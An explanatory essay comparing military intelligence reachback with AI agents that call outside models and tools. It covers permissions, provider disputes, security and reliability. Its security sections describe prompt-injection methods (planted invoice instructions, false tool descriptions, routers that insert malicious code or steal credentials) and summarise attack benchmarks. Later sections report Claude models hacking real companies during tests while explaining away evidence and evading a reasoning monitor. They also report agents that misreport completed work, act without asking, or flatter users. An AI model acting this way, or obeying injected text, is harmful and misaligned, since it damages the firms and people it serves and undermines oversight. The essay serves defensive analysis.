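| Booking agent | Compare fares, reserve one such seat and arrange payment | Up to $900 | After one hour |
| Payment agent | Pay the chosen airline once, for that reservation | Exactly $780, the fare found | After ten minutes |

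The payment agent cannot search for flights or read the calendar, and the booking agent cannot read the calendar either. If S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the sets of actions that the three permissions allow, the payment agent's authority is

A = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ S₃,

meaning only those actions that all three permissions allow. Another agent in the chain can make A smaller but never larger. Engineers call this narrowing attenuation. One way to enforce it is a macaroon, a kind of token to which each holder can add restrictions, such as an amount or a recipient, but from which no later holder can remove them.

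Suppose that the developer skips these steps and gives the payment agent the firm's travel card, with a limit of $10,000. The booking agent opens a page on which a fraudster has written that every passenger must first send a $2,400 deposit to a certain account. It mistakes this text for an instruction and requests the payment, which the payment agent makes. The engineer authorised only a $900 flight, but the bank has no obvious reason to object because the card is genuine and the agent is entitled to use it. Surapani and colleagues call this authority drift, in which the permission at the end of a chain is wider, longer-lasting or harder to trace than the one at the start. In their example, a user asks an agent only to summarise invoices, but text in one message leads a second agent to make a payment.

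The payment agent has become a confused deputy, a program with wide permissions that acts for someone with fewer. The programmer Norm Hardy described the classic case in 1988. A compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to save output under the name of the billing file in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote the bills. The user wasn't allowed to write to that file, but the compiler was, and it had no way to determine which of its permissions it should use for each request.

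With the permissions in the table, the payment service would reject a $2,400 transfer to a stranger because the permission covers only a $780 payment to one airline. It could do this without detecting the fraud. A stricter design removes standing logins, so that each agent can use only the specific permissions others have given it. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies this along the whole chain.

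Scoping permissions does not ensure that agents choose well. A misleading page could still lead the booking agent to reserve an $890 seat when a $780 one was available, without failing any check. The travel agent could also send the same permission to two booking agents to save time. Each could then buy a $780 seat within its limit, and the firm would pay $1,560 for one traveller. The formula checks each chain separately, so the firm also needs a single counter that records whether any agent has already used the permission. The contracting officers who supervised field ordering officers lacked timely totals of this kind.

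A permission can also remain valid after the reason for it has gone. If the supplier cancels the meeting at noon, the travel agent can still buy the ticket until the end of the day unless the engineer's cancellation reaches every agent that holds part of the permission. Very short time limits reduce this risk but may interrupt a legitimate purchase. Surapani and colleagues suggest stricter checks for riskier actions. Here, the agents could search fares freely within a narrow permission, while the engineer would confirm the payment herself.

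### Standards for agent identity

For any of this to work between companies, the airline's payment service must determine who the calling travel software is acting for and within what limits.

Two extensions of OAuth solve part of this problem. Token exchange lets a service swap one token for another that can record whom the caller is acting for, so the payment service could receive a token showing that the request comes from the engineer. Rich Authorization Requests add the details of a particular transaction, such as the $780 amount and the name of the airline.

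Newer proposals deal with agents directly. Surapani and colleagues, whose review runs to mid-2026, describe a draft specification called AI Agent Authentication and Authorization. It treats an agent as a running program with its own identity and delegated authority, and emphasises that information about the user must be kept at each step. The Agent Identity Protocol goes further for calls through the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent. It links tokens in a chain, where each token carries a narrower permission than the one before and evidence of where that permission came from. The chain also provides a record for later audit.

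These proposals largely agree, but Surapani and colleagues caution that the agreement comes from a small number of early sources and is not yet a consensus. The hardest part is to express a purpose in a form that another company's server can check. A spending limit such as "up to $900" is easy to encode, but no widely adopted vocabulary exists for a purpose such as "a flight for the supplier visit". It is also unsettled how quickly an airline would learn that the firm had withdrawn a permission, and whom the airline should trust about what an agent is allowed to do.

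Deployed products are further behind. The main cloud platforms from Amazon, Google and Microsoft can restrict which tools or services an agent may use, but they don't tie each call to the task that justifies it. Surapani and colleagues conclude that few documented systems can reliably trace every important action to a person, keep it within the authority that person delegated, and let the person contest it afterwards. A firm that wants narrow permissions today mostly has to build the checks itself.

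### When the provider is another company

Military reachback depends on someone senior to both sides. When the squadron at Shaw could not serve both its own wing and the forces in the Middle East, the Air Force could choose between them. An AI system's support provider is often a separate company with its own terms of use, so the caller and the provider have no shared superior to appeal to, as the US military discovered in 2026.

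The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in connection with military operations in 2024, according to a court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using the models for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the court's account of what followed. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts should permit "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until the 27th to agree, and Anthropic refused on the 26th. On 3 March Hegseth formally determined that Claude posed a supply-chain risk, and on 6 March the Department ordered its removal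 within 180 days.

The Department argues that a supplier should not restrict lawful military operations, and that it could no longer trust Anthropic. An appeals court in Washington accepted the second point on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing tasks the Department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). This does not mean that Anthropic had altered Claude in this way. At the hearing in May, two judges had also suggested that the unpredictability of AI tools helped to justify the Department's decision (Bloomberg Government, 2026, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

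Anthropic argues that it was concerned about mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones, and that the government punished it for refusing to drop its limits. It had more success in California, where it challenged a parallel designation under a different statute. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the government's record of its reasons "slim", and the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished the company for its criticism.

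On 13 October Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required. By the next day the government had not responded publicly and the court had not ruled on the petition.

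By June the Department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The 180 days ended on 2 September. Vincent's *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026) reports that on 11 September the Department still expected to need until October to move its classified work off Anthropic's models.

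Anthropic's terms limited what it would help with but did not give it a say in which targets to strike. A military support provider can also fall short, as the squadron at Shaw did. The Department's objection is stronger when a provider is harder to replace. A refusal causes little delay if the customer can switch providers in an afternoon, but if switching takes six months, the provider's terms come close to a veto over the operations that depend on it, regardless of who has the authority to decide under the contract.

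This difference affects ordinary firms too. A provider's terms may rule out a request that the firm considers entirely proper, and the agent may discover this only partway through a task. The firm should check those terms against its intended uses before the agent starts work, and have a second provider ready for any call the agent cannot do without.

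## Security: what a request reveals and what a reply can do

A request for outside help may reveal something to people who should not have it, and the reply may lead the caller to do something harmful. The armed forces have elaborate protections for the request and depend more on human judgement for the reply. AI agents face both risks, but the reply is the harder problem because a language model receives advice and instructions as the same stream of text.

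### How the armed forces protect a request

Suppose a squadron abroad asks the analysts in California whether a certain bridge can carry tanks. The question alone suggests what the squadron may attack next.

Everyone who handles it therefore needs a security clearance, which the US government grants after investigating a person's background. The levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. A clearance makes people eligible to see material at their level, but they must also have a need-to-know, meaning their work requires that information. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who studies bridges has no right to read about submarine patrols.

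The question travels over a network separate from the public internet. SIPRNet carries material up to Secret, and JWICS carries Top Secret intelligence. Moving a file between them requires a controlled transfer, which adds delay. Encryption hides the contents in transit. Authentication, which normally accompanies it, lets the receiver detect a message that someone has forged or altered.

None of this hides the fact that the unit is transmitting. CSIS's *Harnessing Edge AI to Strengthen National Security* cites Ukrainian strikes on Russian headquarters at Chornobaivka, which showed how quickly an army can find and destroy a command post. Antennas, generators, vehicles and radio signals all make a post easier to detect. A unit that processes its data on the spot transmits less and keeps the raw data off the network.

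| Measure | Does it keep the request secret? | Does it keep the reply trustworthy? |
|---|---|---|
| Clearance | Yes, by vetting the people who read it | Partly: a vetted analyst is less likely to deceive but can still be wrong |
| Need-to-know | Yes, by limiting how many people read it | No |
| Separate network | Yes, against outsiders | Yes, against outsiders who try to insert a message |
| Encrypted and authenticated link | Yes, in transit | Yes, against forgery and alteration in transit |
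| Fewer and shorter transmissions | No, but they help to hide the unit's position | No |

An authentic reply can still contain an enemy's lie that the analyst believed. Intelligence staff therefore grade what they pass on. A common scheme rates the source from A to F for reliability and the information from 1 to 6 for credibility, so an improbable claim can receive a poor mark even if its source is usually reliable. The officer who reads the report decides how much weight to give it.

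### What an AI agent's request gives away

An AI agent that asks for outside help can reveal far more than its question. Anthropic's advisor tool, for example, sends the adviser the whole transcript. If an earlier tool call returned the supplier's bank details or a password, the adviser receives those too.

Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind observe that tasks requiring a lot of context expose more private information, while tasks requiring none can safely go to less trusted providers. Asking a provider to convert 4,200 Swiss francs into euros reveals almost nothing, but asking it to interpret the surcharge clause reveals what the firm pays and on what terms.

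Encryption helps less than it does on a military network because the provider has to read the request to answer it. Often another company reads it too, because many agents reach models through a router, or relay, an intermediary that offers models from several providers through one connection. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a new one to the provider. The router therefore holds every prompt, reply and tool result in plain text.

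Some routers abuse this position. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers, bought through online marketplaces and shops, and 400 free ones from public communities. Nine inserted malicious code into replies. Seventeen touched Amazon cloud credentials that the researchers had planted as bait, and one took cryptocurrency from a researcher's wallet.

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What the Middleman Delivers*, had more reassuring results from 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5. They screened 3,332 replies and confirmed no malicious insertion. But they chose services that had English interfaces and took credit cards or PayPal, and they sent single, harmless requests that might not provoke an attack. The two sets of results are compatible, and neither gives an attack rate for routers in general. Wu and colleagues also point out that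 a relay can store conversations while returning correct answers, and Liu and colleagues detected thefts only because they had planted something worth stealing.

The obvious protection is to send less. The invoice agent could remove the names and prices and ask only whether a clause with certain wording allows a charge for express freight. The answer may then be less useful, because an adviser who sees one clause cannot notice that another caps all surcharges. Results from the MinionS protocol show that this loss can be small even when the large model never reads the document. But the large model still received the extracted answers, which for a medical record may be the most sensitive part.

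A firm could instead run the adviser on its own machines, as a forward unit might process its own data. It would then lose access to the strongest models, because their developers do not release them for others to run.

### Advice and instructions in one channel

Suppose an analyst's memo quotes a captured letter that ends "withdraw to the river at once". The officer who reads the memo learns that somebody gave this order, but he does not withdraw, because he knows the quoted words are evidence and his own orders come from his commander.

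A language model has no equally firm way to make this distinction. Its context combines the developer's instructions, the user's request and text returned by tools in one sequence. Developers mark where each part begins and train models to give the developer and user priority, but the model still has to infer from text which instructions to follow. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) therefore argues that warnings and markers make attacks harder but don't remove the weakness.

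Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as a way for untrusted text to borrow the user's authority. An email inbox, for example, is something an agent needs permission to read, but it is also full of messages from strangers. The danger can enter the invoice agent's context in several forms:

- **A planted instruction.** A note in the supplier's invoice tells the agent to send the payment to a different account.
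- **A false tool description.** Agents choose tools by reading descriptions that the tools' suppliers write. A dishonest supplier could describe a currency converter as needing the whole invoice when it needs only an amount. The agent reads the description before it calls anything.
- **A tampered result.** A router changes the amount in an honest reply, or a customer enters a false figure in a record that the agent will read.

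Some of these also work on human readers. An officer would ignore the order in the captured letter, but he might well believe its false account of where the enemy's tanks are. The difference between people and models is therefore greatest for planted instructions and much smaller for false facts.

### How often agents fall for it

One large public test was a competition that Gray Swan AI, a security company, ran with several leading developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each participant controlled one piece of text that an agent would read during an ordinary task, such as an email or a web page. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and leave no sign of it in its final message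 to the user.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable. Attacks on them succeeded 4.82% of the time, compared with 2.51% for coding agents. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely have this information.

A low success rate per attempt gives limited comfort against an attacker who can keep trying. Claude Opus 4.5 withstood 99.5% of about 12,000 attempts, yet at least one attack succeeded in 13 of its 37 scenarios. Its roughly 60 failures would have affected about 30 scenarios if they had been scattered at random, so they were evidently concentrated in certain situations, partly because participants could choose where to attack. A firm needs to know whether its own use is one of those situations, and it can't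 learn that from an average.

Newer models do much better on the same attacks. Google DeepMind's Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, note that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fail on fewer than 1% of them. They then built a stronger attacker, in which 16 AI agents shared notes and made up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. The attacker always tried to trigger a tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as recording somebody's vital signs when the user had asked to book a tutor.

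When the new Gemini 4 Argon attacked, every defending model failed in some scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon itself resisted in 87% of scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66% over all 320. Three leading open-weight models, which anyone can download, resisted in only 1%. But when earlier Gemini models attacked, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario over 150 attempts. Its apparent security depended on the attacker's strength, so these results will become outdated as attackers improve.

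These results do not measure the risk from a finished product, for two reasons. Kurakin and colleagues switched off the defences that Google runs outside its models. Also, a model that follows a harmless stray instruction might still refuse a harmful one, though they argue that an attacker could combine harmless-looking steps into a harmful sequence.

An attack's measured success rate can depend heavily on the scoring method. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* scored the same recorded runs in two ways. The success rate was 21.7% when the agent only had to use the tool the attacker wanted, but 1.2% when it also had to enter the attacker's details.

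### False facts get past more defences than false orders

Most tests use planted instructions that give an agent a new task. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, tested attacks that corrupt the task the agent already has. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to base the refund on the platform's order record. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence supports $1,074.99, for example by citing a nonexistent refund policy. An agent that believes this evidence still performs its assigned task with the right tool, but it pays too much.

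Zhang and colleagues define prompt injection as text meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make, whether or not the text reads like a command. For example, a buyer may say why she wants a refund but may not set the amount.

They built 90 cases of this kind and wrote several versions of each attack. Some versions stated a new goal, such as paying the larger refund, while others made a false claim, such as that the record authorised the larger amount. The table gives averages over five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.

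| Defence | How it works | Success of new-goal attacks | Success of false-fact attacks | Tasks completed when nobody attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 15.0% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Spotlighting | Marks tool results as data | 12.7% | 18.9% | 98.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after each result | 6.3% | 15.8% | 98.5% |
| DRIFT, filter only | Removes text that looks like an injection | 2.4% | 12.1% | 98.0% |
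| DRIFT, full | Also checks actions against a plan | 2.5% | 11.4% | 88.9% |
| Progent | Checks actions against rules that a model writes for the task | 12.4% | 18.1% | 74.9% |
| ARGUS | Allows a change only if the request or sound evidence supports it | 8.1% | 12.3% | 78.9% |
| CaMeL | Tracks where each value came from and requires trusted sources for important ones | 1.3% | 1.3% | 13.3% |

Marking tool results as data did nothing against false facts, which makes sense because the agent is supposed to use data. The DRIFT filter offered the best trade-off. It reduced both kinds of attack without reducing the number of tasks completed, but attacks using false facts still succeeded five times as often as those using new goals. In tests on two of the models, the filter completely removed about 80% of the text that stated a new goal and about 30% of the text that misstated facts or their meaning.

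Checking actions against a plan or a set of rules added little. Progent and the full version of DRIFT blocked at most 9.7% of the corrupted actions, because the plan does call for a refund and only the amount is wrong.

CaMeL almost eliminated the attacks, but the agent then finished only about one task in eight. Some of the protection must come from inaction, because an agent that issues few refunds has few chances to issue a wrong one. The tasks were also a poor fit for CaMeL, because the agent had to find many of the important values in retrieved material as it worked. A firm whose agent does narrower, more predictable work might see a much smaller drop in completed tasks.

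Simple instructions can still help against planted commands. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on long command-line tasks, where attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. On a subset of especially successful attacks, stricter instructions to the model cut the rate from 58.2% to 14.3%, while ready-made safety filters cut it only to about 44%. The stricter instructions also made some models noticeably less useful.

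Zhang and colleagues suggest that software should accept each important value only from a source with the authority to set it. The refund tool, for instance, could read the amount from the order record and ignore any figure the model supplies. The invoice agent could take the supplier's bank account only from the firm's own register. Someone has to decide in advance which source governs each of these values, and the agent cannot act on a genuine change of bank account until a person updates the register.

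This approach has a limit in reachback. If the firm asks a contracts specialist what a clause means, she is the authorised source, so a false answer from her is misinformation rather than prompt injection by Zhang and colleagues' definition. Detecting it normally takes independent evidence. The agent could put the same question to a second provider, but it would have to pay again, reveal the contract to another party and still choose between the answers if they differed.

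### Approved providers and signed replies

A firm can reduce both risks by letting its agent contact only providers it has checked. Without that limit, the agent could choose from a very large number of tools. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published in public Model Context Protocol repositories between November 2024 and February 2026. With a short list, the firm gives up some useful tools and the lower prices that many relays offer, and it may have no substitute when an approved provider fails.

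Approval also goes out of date. Wu and colleagues compared the relays' answers with those of the official services, then repeated the test 11 to 18 days later. Seven of the 35 relay-model pairings changed between passing and failing. Four relays returned tool calls in the first round even though the request had disabled tools, and none did in the second. The agent's own software should therefore refuse any tool call the firm has not allowed, however reputable the provider. It should also hold back a tool whose description has changed until somebody has read the new version, which adds work for the firm at every update.

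A router may alter even a trustworthy provider's reply. Screening may miss a change that looks normal, and a log does not prove who wrote the reply. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) proposes that providers sign their replies cryptographically so that the agent can detect any alteration. This would give AI systems something close to the authenticated military link, although a signed reply could still be wrong. Providers would have to adopt signing, however, and in April 2026 Liu and colleagues found none that protected replies all the way from the model to the client. Routers that legitimately convert replies from one format to another would also need a way to do so without invalidating the signature.

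### An open line out

A request can also do harm by acting on the system that receives it. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. In each test, the model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it had no internet access, but the test environments, which an outside partner had built, were connected to the internet by mistake.

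Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after identifying the company as real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. The fourth incident, which Anthropic has studied less closely, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

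Anthropic's first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026), described the events as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The harsher September assessment found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. When Anthropic reran parts of the Mythos 5 test with clearer signs that the internet was real, the model mostly continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

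In these incidents, Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had removed the safeguards against hacking that its released products have. It considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Telling the models in the prompt that they had no internet access did not restrain them, and it gave them a reason to treat real companies as part of the exercise.

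Monitoring is a less certain protection than isolation. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action, catch this behaviour reliably. But another new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because that reasoning led it to conclude wrongly that the environment was simulated.

An agent that relies on reachback cannot be completely isolated, because it needs an outside connection to ask for help. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident in which the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model again took unauthorised actions. The firm should therefore use network controls, rather than the prompt, to block every destination except the approved providers. It also has to limit what the agent can do at each one. Many coding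 agents have good reason to download packages from PyPI, but a rule that allowed connections to PyPI without restricting actions there would have let Mythos 5 publish a package.

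## Reliability: poor answers, unreported failures and lost links

A secure connection to an approved provider can still deliver a poor answer, and eventually it will fail to deliver one. The armed forces have had both problems. Two intelligence officers who served in Afghanistan have been unusually blunt about the poor answers, and one admits that he helped to hide them.

### Praised, then thrown away

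Between 2012 and 2014, Marine intelligence battalions in the United States supported the headquarters at Camp Leatherneck in Helmand, southern Afghanistan. The Marine Corps had chosen Helmand to test a new plan for analysts at home to give commanders the same quality of support for less money. Nappi (2017), in *Intel Reachback and the Emperor's New Clothes*, calls the result "an unmitigated failure" that the official reports recorded as a success.

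Nappi, a Marine major, worked on both the receiving and the producing side of reachback. From September 2012 to March 2013 he served at Leatherneck, alongside the staff who received the products. They despised the analysis from home, but they accepted it and threw it away because the project was too prominent to criticise safely. In the summer of 2013 he took command of the company in California that was about to take over the work. It reserved 114 of its 220 Marines for reachback so that nobody could give them other jobs, and they worked shifts around the clock. Important visitors came to see them and heard reports from Afghanistan that reachback was going well.

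In May 2014 Nappi deployed to Leatherneck to relieve the unit that his Marines had been supporting. Within a week he noticed that none of the Marines' products appeared in the briefings. The unit told him it had never used them, because it was easier to accept and praise them and laugh about them afterwards. Nappi then wrote a glowing review himself for the official after-action report.

He illustrates the problem with a hypothetical example. A senior intelligence officer in Afghanistan has worked for 18 hours and has questions about the latest reports. His staff send them to the United States and he goes to bed. The analyst who receives them, a corporal, must rely on the wording because the officer is asleep and can't clarify it. The corporal has never met the officer, who has no say in his performance marks, and the corporal's wife is on the phone because their child needs collecting from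 school, so he does the minimum and leaves.

In the morning the officer finds a barely passable answer. To get a better one, he would have to explain what is wrong with the first and wait another day, because the analyst is now asleep. He gives the question to an officer in his own building and tells her not to send any more questions home.

Nappi writes that doing the minimum was the norm, but he gives no counts. He also connects the work to drug use, drinking and low morale among the analysts, who knew that their efforts were in vain. He bases this on what he saw and what colleagues later told him, and months of night shifts could explain some of these problems.

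### Office hours and second-choice staff

Adam Maisel, an Army Reserve intelligence officer, worked with several reachback cells during three deployments to Afghanistan. In a 2018 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he writes that all of them fell short. The deployed staffs worked 24 hours a day, while the cells at home generally worked 12 and closed on weekends and holidays. Daily meetings between the two usually became weekly. Even the daily meetings took place at the change of shift, when one crew was tired and the other had not yet started.

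Cell members also seemed to care less about their work the farther they were from the unit they supported. Units sent their strongest people to Afghanistan, so the cells often got soldiers fresh from training or close to leaving the service.

But longer hours and better staff would not have been enough. Nappi's Marines worked around the clock, and their products still went unused. The Texas National Guard, which sent its division headquarters on two tours in a row, staffed its cell with people who would deploy next and so had good reason to follow events closely. Maisel found that this cell also remained marginal.

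Both men report personal experience, and neither measured the quality of the analysis. Nappi's account deserves extra weight because he admits to writing one of the misleading reviews. His account also gives reason to be cautious about after-action reports in general, including those used in RAND's study of contracting.

### Where reachback worked

The analysts at Beale did useful work during the Kosovo war, and they could clear up vague questions by phone. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, they called the commander when a target needed immediate attention and he needed more expertise.

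Nappi, too, acknowledges that reachback did well at maps, terrain models, target packages and counter-intelligence reports that compiled published material. In his example, the same overworked officer wants a study of the rivers and water in an area where his unit may operate next month. Analysts at home can search the same databases over a faster connection. They send a usable draft the next morning, the officer asks for a couple more details, and the finished study is ready by the third day.

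The correction took about as long here as it would have in the failed case. The delay did no harm because the operation was a month away and the draft was already good enough to use. The officer could also see what was missing from a map by looking at it, whereas a judgement about what the enemy intends is much harder to check.

Maisel proposes a similar division of labour, in which the cells do long studies and the deployed staff handle the day's events. He would also have the cells fill gaps in the forward headquarters rather than copy its structure. During his first deployment, for example, the headquarters lost its specialists on the enemy's finances, and a cell at home could have taken over their work.

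He recommends that units train together and stay paired for years. As evidence that distance is manageable, he cites his own nine-person team from 2018, whose members were spread over several states and two countries. The team ran a small reachback cell during RIMPAC, a large naval exercise in the Pacific, and coordinated well using ordinary office software. But this was an easier test than Afghanistan, because the team had planned the work together beforehand and was not under fire.

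### Why nobody fixed it

The analysts in California did not know what the officer in Helmand already knew, or why he was asking. They also faced few consequences when an answer was useless. Honest complaints might have fixed both problems, but the analysts received praise instead, and so did the generals who might have changed the arrangement.

Praising the product was easier for the forward unit than complaining about it. A complaint would have meant a day's delay and some political risk, whereas officers could throw the product away without consequence. Each officer's choice was reasonable from his position, but together these choices kept 114 people busy on work that hardly anyone read.

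Some of these problems have no equivalent in AI. A model's answers are as good on a Sunday night as on a Monday morning. Unpopular shifts, childcare and time zones matter only when the support provider is a person. However, the problems of missing context and lack of feedback apply to AI almost unchanged.

### Requests that leave things out

Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind offer two ideas from the study of human organisations that help explain how a poor answer gets through. One is the authority gradient, a steep gap in skill or rank that can cause errors. The senior party may wrongly assume the junior one knows something and leave it out of the request, and the junior party may be reluctant to object to a request that looks wrong.

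When an AI agent consults a larger model, the more capable party usually answers the question, whereas in Helmand the senior party asked it. The larger model may then give advice that is too complicated for the agent to follow, as GPT-4o did with the small model in the Minions experiments. The agent may also accept a doubtful answer too readily.

The other idea is the zone of indifference, the range of instructions someone will carry out without thinking critically about them. Tomašev and colleagues argue that safety training and the developer's instructions set this zone for current AI systems. If a request breaks no firm rule, the model complies. When work passes down a chain of agents, a small misunderstanding can reach the last agent without any of them questioning it.

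Suppose the invoice agent asks a larger model whether the supplier's contract allows a surcharge for express freight. It sends the clause but not the order. The larger model correctly replies that it does, and the agent pays the $500 surcharge. But the firm had ordered standard delivery, so the supplier was not entitled to the money. The question was reasonable, and no security check would have found anything wrong with it or the answer.

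Tomašev and colleagues want designers to build in "dynamic cognitive friction", meaning that an agent should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to query or to show to a person. Too much friction would make agents tiresome. When Scale AI tested whether agents ask for missing facts, at best roughly half of their questions were relevant. A simpler measure is to require every adviser to state what its answer depends on. An answer such as "Yes, if the order specified express delivery" would have sent the agent back to the order record.

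Feedback is harder to arrange for AI systems. A model that gives advice normally gets no report of whether the firm paid the right amount, and the agent may discard the advice without telling anyone. In the ARIA experiments, most of the failed software repairs failed mainly because the cheap model had ignored relevant advice. That ignored advice is the closest AI equivalent of the products in the Leatherneck bin. A corporal could learn from a complaint by the next night, but a deployed model generally stays the same until its developer retrains it.

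Feedback is therefore most useful to the firm, which can change the provider or the wording of the requests. The firm could record how often advice changes what the agent does, and how those cases turn out. If advice rarely changes anything, the firm is paying for advice it does not use. It needs to record outcomes anyway, because the rule for when to call depends on an accurate measure of how often the agent succeeds with help.

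### Failures that users do not notice

Asking people whether their agents work well is a poor substitute for such records. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) examines what goes wrong when people hand tasks to AI agents. The researchers collected 163,487 posts written between January 2025 and June 2026 in eight Reddit communities, and used a language model to find those that described an agent mishandling a task. The model identified 4,367 posts containing 6,623 separate failures, which the researchers sorted into 23 categories. The table lists some of these categories.

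| What the agent did | Failures reported | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 1,017 | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 863 | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected plan | 763 | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 679 | 10.3% |
| Took a consequential step without asking | 276 | 4.2% |
| Expressed more certainty than it should have | 237 | 3.6% |
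| Asked when it should have gone ahead | 81 | 1.2% |

In one case, a user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, despite claiming it had. Users complained more than three times as often about agents that acted without asking as about agents that asked too much.

These figures are not failure rates, because people post about what annoys them, the sample leaned towards coding communities, and users can't report failures they don't notice. The classifier also missed about a third of the failures in 95 posts that two of the researchers labelled by hand, though nearly everything it flagged was right.

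Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 experienced users. Only 36 described a specific failure when asked to recall one they had experienced. But when participants read short scenarios, every category of failure was familiar to at least one person from experience. The most extreme case was excessive flattery, which 13 of the 16 people who read about it had experienced but none of the 73 had mentioned unprompted. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had practically no correlation with how many people in the survey had experienced it. After-action reports would therefore have missed many failures, even if users had written them honestly.

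The users tended to rate more serious kinds of failure as harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61 across the 23 categories). False accounts of completed work were among the failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice. The study collected opinions and did not test which failures people actually notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as milder and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, so some of the correlation may reflect fear of failures that raters had not experienced.

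The study covers only people who delegate to agents, but an agent that asks a supplier's agent to check a shipping record also depends on an honest account of what the other agent did. Mittal and colleagues recommend that software show users direct evidence of the work, such as screenshots or replays, instead of the agent's own summary. An agent could likewise ask for a copy of the shipping record, not just a statement about it.

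### When the link fails

The US Air Force experienced a limited loss of support during an exercise in September 1999. More than 5,000 airmen at 11 main locations tested whether staff in the United States could prepare the air tasking order, the daily plan for every aircraft in a campaign, and send it to a command post in South Korea. The staff sent the order, but one computer system crashed repeatedly, and each time they had to work out by hand which aircraft should attack which targets. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that this slowed their decisions. They could continue because they still knew how to do the work themselves.

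The Pentagon's review found that during the Kosovo air campaign a few months earlier, users' briefing slides, images and email had threatened to overload systems across the theatre, and people had struggled to find urgent information among everything else. A link can also fail in part. When the four-day bombing of Iraq began in December 1998, the senior air commander was still flying to the region. He could telephone his staff in Saudi Arabia but could not receive intelligence data or the tasking order until he landed.

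None of these failures involved an enemy. In the RAND study *Distributed Operations in a Contested Environment*, Priebe, Vick and colleagues (2019) warn that in a war against another great power, the Air Force could no longer assume reliable communications, as it had come to do. Centralised planning would let an enemy disrupt the whole air campaign by attacking a few targets. They note that spreading operations over more bases, with less central control, would take more resources, and they recommend regular exercises in which communications fail.

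In 2026, Project Dynamis, a Marine Corps programme for sharing battlefield data, agreed to evaluate software that could help keep AI tools running when connections to distant servers fail. Defense One's *Marines eye cloudless networks to keep AI tools running* describes the software, made by a company named Ditto, which connects phones, radios and drones directly to one another. Two devices a hundred metres apart could still exchange data if a distant server were down, which may be impossible in an ordinary network.

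Most of the claims for this approach come from the company. Marine documents describe tests with "degraded or denied" communications, but Defense One found few details about them and did not find out whether any test had cut off the cloud itself. A local network lets the remaining devices share what they have, but if the model that answered their questions was in a data centre, they still need another model.

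### Stop, fall back or bring the help along

An agent that loses its support provider can stop or continue with a weaker model of its own. Its owner can avoid the problem by putting the full capability on site beforehand.

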